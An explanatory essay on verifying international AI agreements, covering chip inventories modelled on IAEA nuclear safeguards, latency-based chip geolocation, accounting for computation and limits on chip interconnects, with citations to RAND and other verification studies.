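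TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced processors. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore register each chip at the factory, follow it through testing and packaging, and check that it arrived at a declared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, concludes that chips are easier to account for than the other things AI developers need, because they are specialised and physically large in total. Electricity and water have too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up almost no space.

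Inspectors already use a similar system for nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that a nuclear facility must report the type, quantity, form and location of all its material. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks these lists against its own inspections and calculates whether anything is missing. For chips, the calculation would be

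missing chips = chips at the last count + chips received − chips sent away or destroyed − chips counted now

Chips should be easier to count than plutonium. A plant that dissolves fuel has to measure plutonium in liquids, and every measurement has an error. If the plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and could measure the total only to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could be missing without anyone being sure. That is enough for ten bombs, at the 8 kilograms a country might need for its first. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so a careful count should be exact.

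A small error in accounting for chips would still matter, because the 146,000 needed for a run like Grok 4's are only 0.7 percent of the 20.2 million in the world. Outsiders cannot yet name the owners of 22 percent of the world's chips, so an agreement would have to begin with a search for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments would need to do this search only once if they then tracked all new chips successfully.

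After the first count, inspectors could use cameras and seals to check that chips stayed where they were. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. The reply has to carry a secret digital key that identifies the chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer from another place, and Scher and Thiergart consider current chips too easy to tamper with.

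A government might try to smuggle chips, falsely report them as scrapped, use older, unregistered ones, or make its own. The Soviet Union probably made its own calcium after relying on Bitterfeld, but replacing TSMC would be far harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could now secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips, though secret production may become easier if less advanced chips are enough for dangerous models.

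Krawec considers chip inventories sound in principle but rates their feasibility low for now, because no international body has the authority to demand them. She gives a much higher rating to a public database of news reports, company announcements and shipping data, because independent researchers could start one without permission.

### Checking what the chips compute

Counting chips cannot show whether their owner is using them for forbidden training. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the search for undeclared computing from the task of checking declared computing. One way to check it is to add up all the work an operator can prove it did and compare that with what its chips could have done:

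unexplained computation = capacity of the chips − verified work

This has the same weakness as the krypton-85 subtraction. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed does about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If inspectors verified 95 percent of that computation, the remaining 6 × 10^25 FLOP would still be six times one of the proposed limits.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to verify compliance. Chips could record their own work, devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors could also rerun small parts of a declared job on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. The personnel methods could start soonest, while most of the technical ones need further research.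 AI companies and governments would also want proof that the equipment was not copying their models or data.

Another approach is to make the chips unsuitable for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. They could still answer users' questions, because text requires very little data, but they could not efficiently exchange the much larger corrections needed for training. Methods that reduce the data exchanged in training would weaken the restriction, so inspectors might have to tighten it over time.

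Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Their plan would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility, checked by both sides, that could test sensitive material without revealing it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, calls for government support to develop them, so that the two countries could control the speed of AI development without trusting each other blindly. Neither work describes an agreement that already uses these tools.
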